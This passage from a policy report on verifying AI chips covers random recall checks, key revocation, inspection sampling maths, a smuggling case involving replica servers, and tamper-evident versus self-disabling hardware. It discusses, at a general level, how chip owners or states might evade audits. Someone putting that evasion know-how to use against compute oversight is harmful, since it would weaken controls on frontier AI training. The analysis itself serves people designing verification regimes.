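IAPS proposes a check that a decoy can't pass. A regulator picks serial numbers at random and asks the owners to send in those chips, for example to the nearest US embassy or consulate, within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. The proposal needs a registry of chip ownership and staff who can recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. IAPS argues that the burden on owners would be small, because data centres already replace broken chips. It cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators at a US supercomputing centre, where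 staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

A regulator can also use that figure to interpret missed reports. In a registered fleet of 10,000 accelerators, about 45 replacements a year would be normal. An attack with an 80 per cent success rate destroys 2,500 chips for every 10,000 it unlocks, too many to pass off as ordinary failures. Destroying ten chips to develop the method would attract no attention. An owner could therefore develop the method in secret and wait to attack the rest of the fleet until secrecy no longer mattered.

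### Revocation and recovery

When a regulator learns that someone has copied a chip's key, the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers will reject any report signed with that key. The chip can still compute, because its cores run whether or not verifiers accept its reports. If the chip also needs a licence, the issuer can refuse to renew it, and the chip stops when its current allowance runs out. This works only if each licence is tied to the chip's identity and the attacker hasn't bypassed the licence check or stolen the issuer's key.

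Revoking a stolen key causes much more disruption if many chips share it. The verifier can't tell which reports come from honest owners, so it has to reject every report made with that key. Chips whose only secret is stored in fuses can't receive a new one, so their owners would have to replace them or submit to inspections. Giving each batch of chips its own key reduces the number of owners affected.

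Recovery is easiest when the flaw is in the main firmware. The manufacturer releases a corrected version, which gives each chip a new signing key under DICE, and verifiers stop accepting the old version. The security module that CNAS outlines would force owners to install the correction.

An attacker may have used the flaw for months before the update, and any false reports from that period carry the same valid signatures as the true ones. If the attacker used the flaw to read the device secret, they can also compute the new keys. A regulator would therefore want to examine some of the chips after a serious flaw.

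### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an owner has altered k of N chips and inspectors choose m at random. The chance that they choose at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m chips out of N. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives this formula for audits of data, and it applies equally to chips. If the owner has altered 100 of 10,000 chips and the inspectors choose 300, P is 95.3 per cent. Treating each choice as independent gives almost the same result, 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95.1 per cent.

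Sampling finds widespread cheating more easily than it finds a few altered chips. For a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one altered chip, the number of inspections needed is roughly 3 divided by the altered share of the fleet. If the share is 1 per cent, about 300 inspections are enough for a fleet of 10,000 or of a million. If the owner of a million chips has altered only 100 of them, the inspectors need about 29,500 inspections. In a fleet of 10,000 with ten altered chips, 300 inspections have only a 26 per cent chance of including one.

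In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calculated how many inspections it would take to find forbidden training runs. In that scheme, each chip records a fingerprint of the model's weights at random times, about once every ten days. Inspectors look for at least one chip that holds a fingerprint from a forbidden run or shows tampering. To enforce a limit of about 10^25 operations on an owner of 100,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent chance of catching each violation within 30 days, they would need 771 inspections a year. This detection rate is guaranteed only for runs at least twice the limit, because a run that barely exceeds it leaves few incriminating fingerprints.

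For a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considered a stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. A 90 per cent chance of detection would require 58,000 to 580,000 inspections a year. The paper estimated that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in their inventories.

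### What the inspectors must be able to reach and see

These probabilities assume that the inspectors choose from a complete list of chips. An owner who keeps altered chips in an unregistered building removes them from the sample. The probabilities also assume that the owner can't predict which chips will be chosen, or swap a chip after learning that it was chosen. If the owner says a chosen chip is lost or broken, the inspectors have to count it as a possible violation, because otherwise the owner could say this about exactly the chips that would fail.

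The inspectors also have to receive the chip they asked for. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China, including about $510 million of servers in a few weeks of 2025. It alleged that they set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that surveillance cameras filmed people removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the replicas, and that the same replicas later fooled a Commerce Department audit. If the allegations are true, checking more randomly chosen servers would not have helped, because the auditors would have accepted each replica.

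IAPS suggests screening chips by serial number, then having each chip prove its identity with a signature while it is running. This would expose a non-working replica but not a working device that contains an extracted key, so inspectors would also have to examine the hardware and run a demanding computation on it.

Finally, the inspectors have to recognise the alteration. If they recognise it on a chosen chip with probability q, the chance of detection with 300 inspections is about

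P = 1 − (1 − 0.01q)^300.

When q is one half, P falls from 95 to 78 per cent. When q is one tenth, P falls to 26 per cent, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 chips to get back to 95 per cent. These figures may be optimistic, because an owner will probably use the same technique on every chip, and inspectors who don't know the technique may miss it every time.

Shavit expects most hardware attacks to damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially in tamper-evident packaging. That is reasonable for drilling and ion-beam editing, but the attacks on Infineon's library and AMD's processors left the silicon intact, and optical probing may leave few traces. A sealed enclosure would help against all of these attacks, because the attacker would have to open it to reach the chip or its power supply.

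### Tamper evidence or hardware that disables itself

Ansari's case for tamper evidence, modeled on nuclear safeguards, depends on who is attacking. Against companies and well-resourced non-state groups, the hardware should make cheating more expensive than complying. Against a state, the hardware only needs to ensure that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later.

The sampling figures support this for an owner who wants to cheat in secret. Inspections limit how many chips such an owner can alter, and a few dozen altered accelerators can't train a frontier model. A large operation also involves more people who might talk. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's emissions fraud, and expect that a state might use hundreds of specialists. A false alarm from a seal also leads only to an inspection, whereas one from a self-disabling enclosure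 can mean losing an accelerator.

Ansari acknowledges that the nuclear comparison has limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't find them, and the IAEA can inspect only with the consent of the states involved. IAPS adds that the agency's early inspections focused on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency has since used a wider range of information about each country.

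The case for hardware that disables itself is that some owners won't care about being caught. Petrie and Aarne describe a state that openly breaks a treaty and assigns thousands of experts to unlocking its accelerators. Inspectors would learn nothing new from broken seals. A commitment about future use can hold against such a state only if an attack ruins the chip before it removes the restriction. Smuggled chips raise the same problem because no inspector will see them.

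In the cost model, self-disablement works by lowering the success rate. If it reduced the rate in the earlier example to 10 per cent, each unlocked chip would cost

4,000/0.1 + 30,000 × 0.9/0.1 = $310,000.

A determined government might pay the resulting $3.1 billion for 10,000 working chips. It would also need 100,000 chips to start with, and a country under export controls could find those harder to get than the money.

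A self-disabling chip is also a risk to honest owners. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design could plant a backdoor to sabotage accelerators elsewhere, as the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. A mechanism built to destroy the chip would be an obvious target for such a backdoor. Buyers who already suspect that American chips contain kill switches would have good reason to object.

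CNAS recommends starting with tamper-evident chips, where occasional inspections are possible, and adding stronger protection in later generations so that inspections matter less. This plan's weakness is that a state could leave a treaty while it still holds chips from the first stage. How much that matters depends partly on whether the state can automate opening them. If teams have to open each chip by hand, many of the chips may be too old for frontier work by the time they finish. A machine that could open 10,000 in ten weeks would leave the state with a fleet it could still use.
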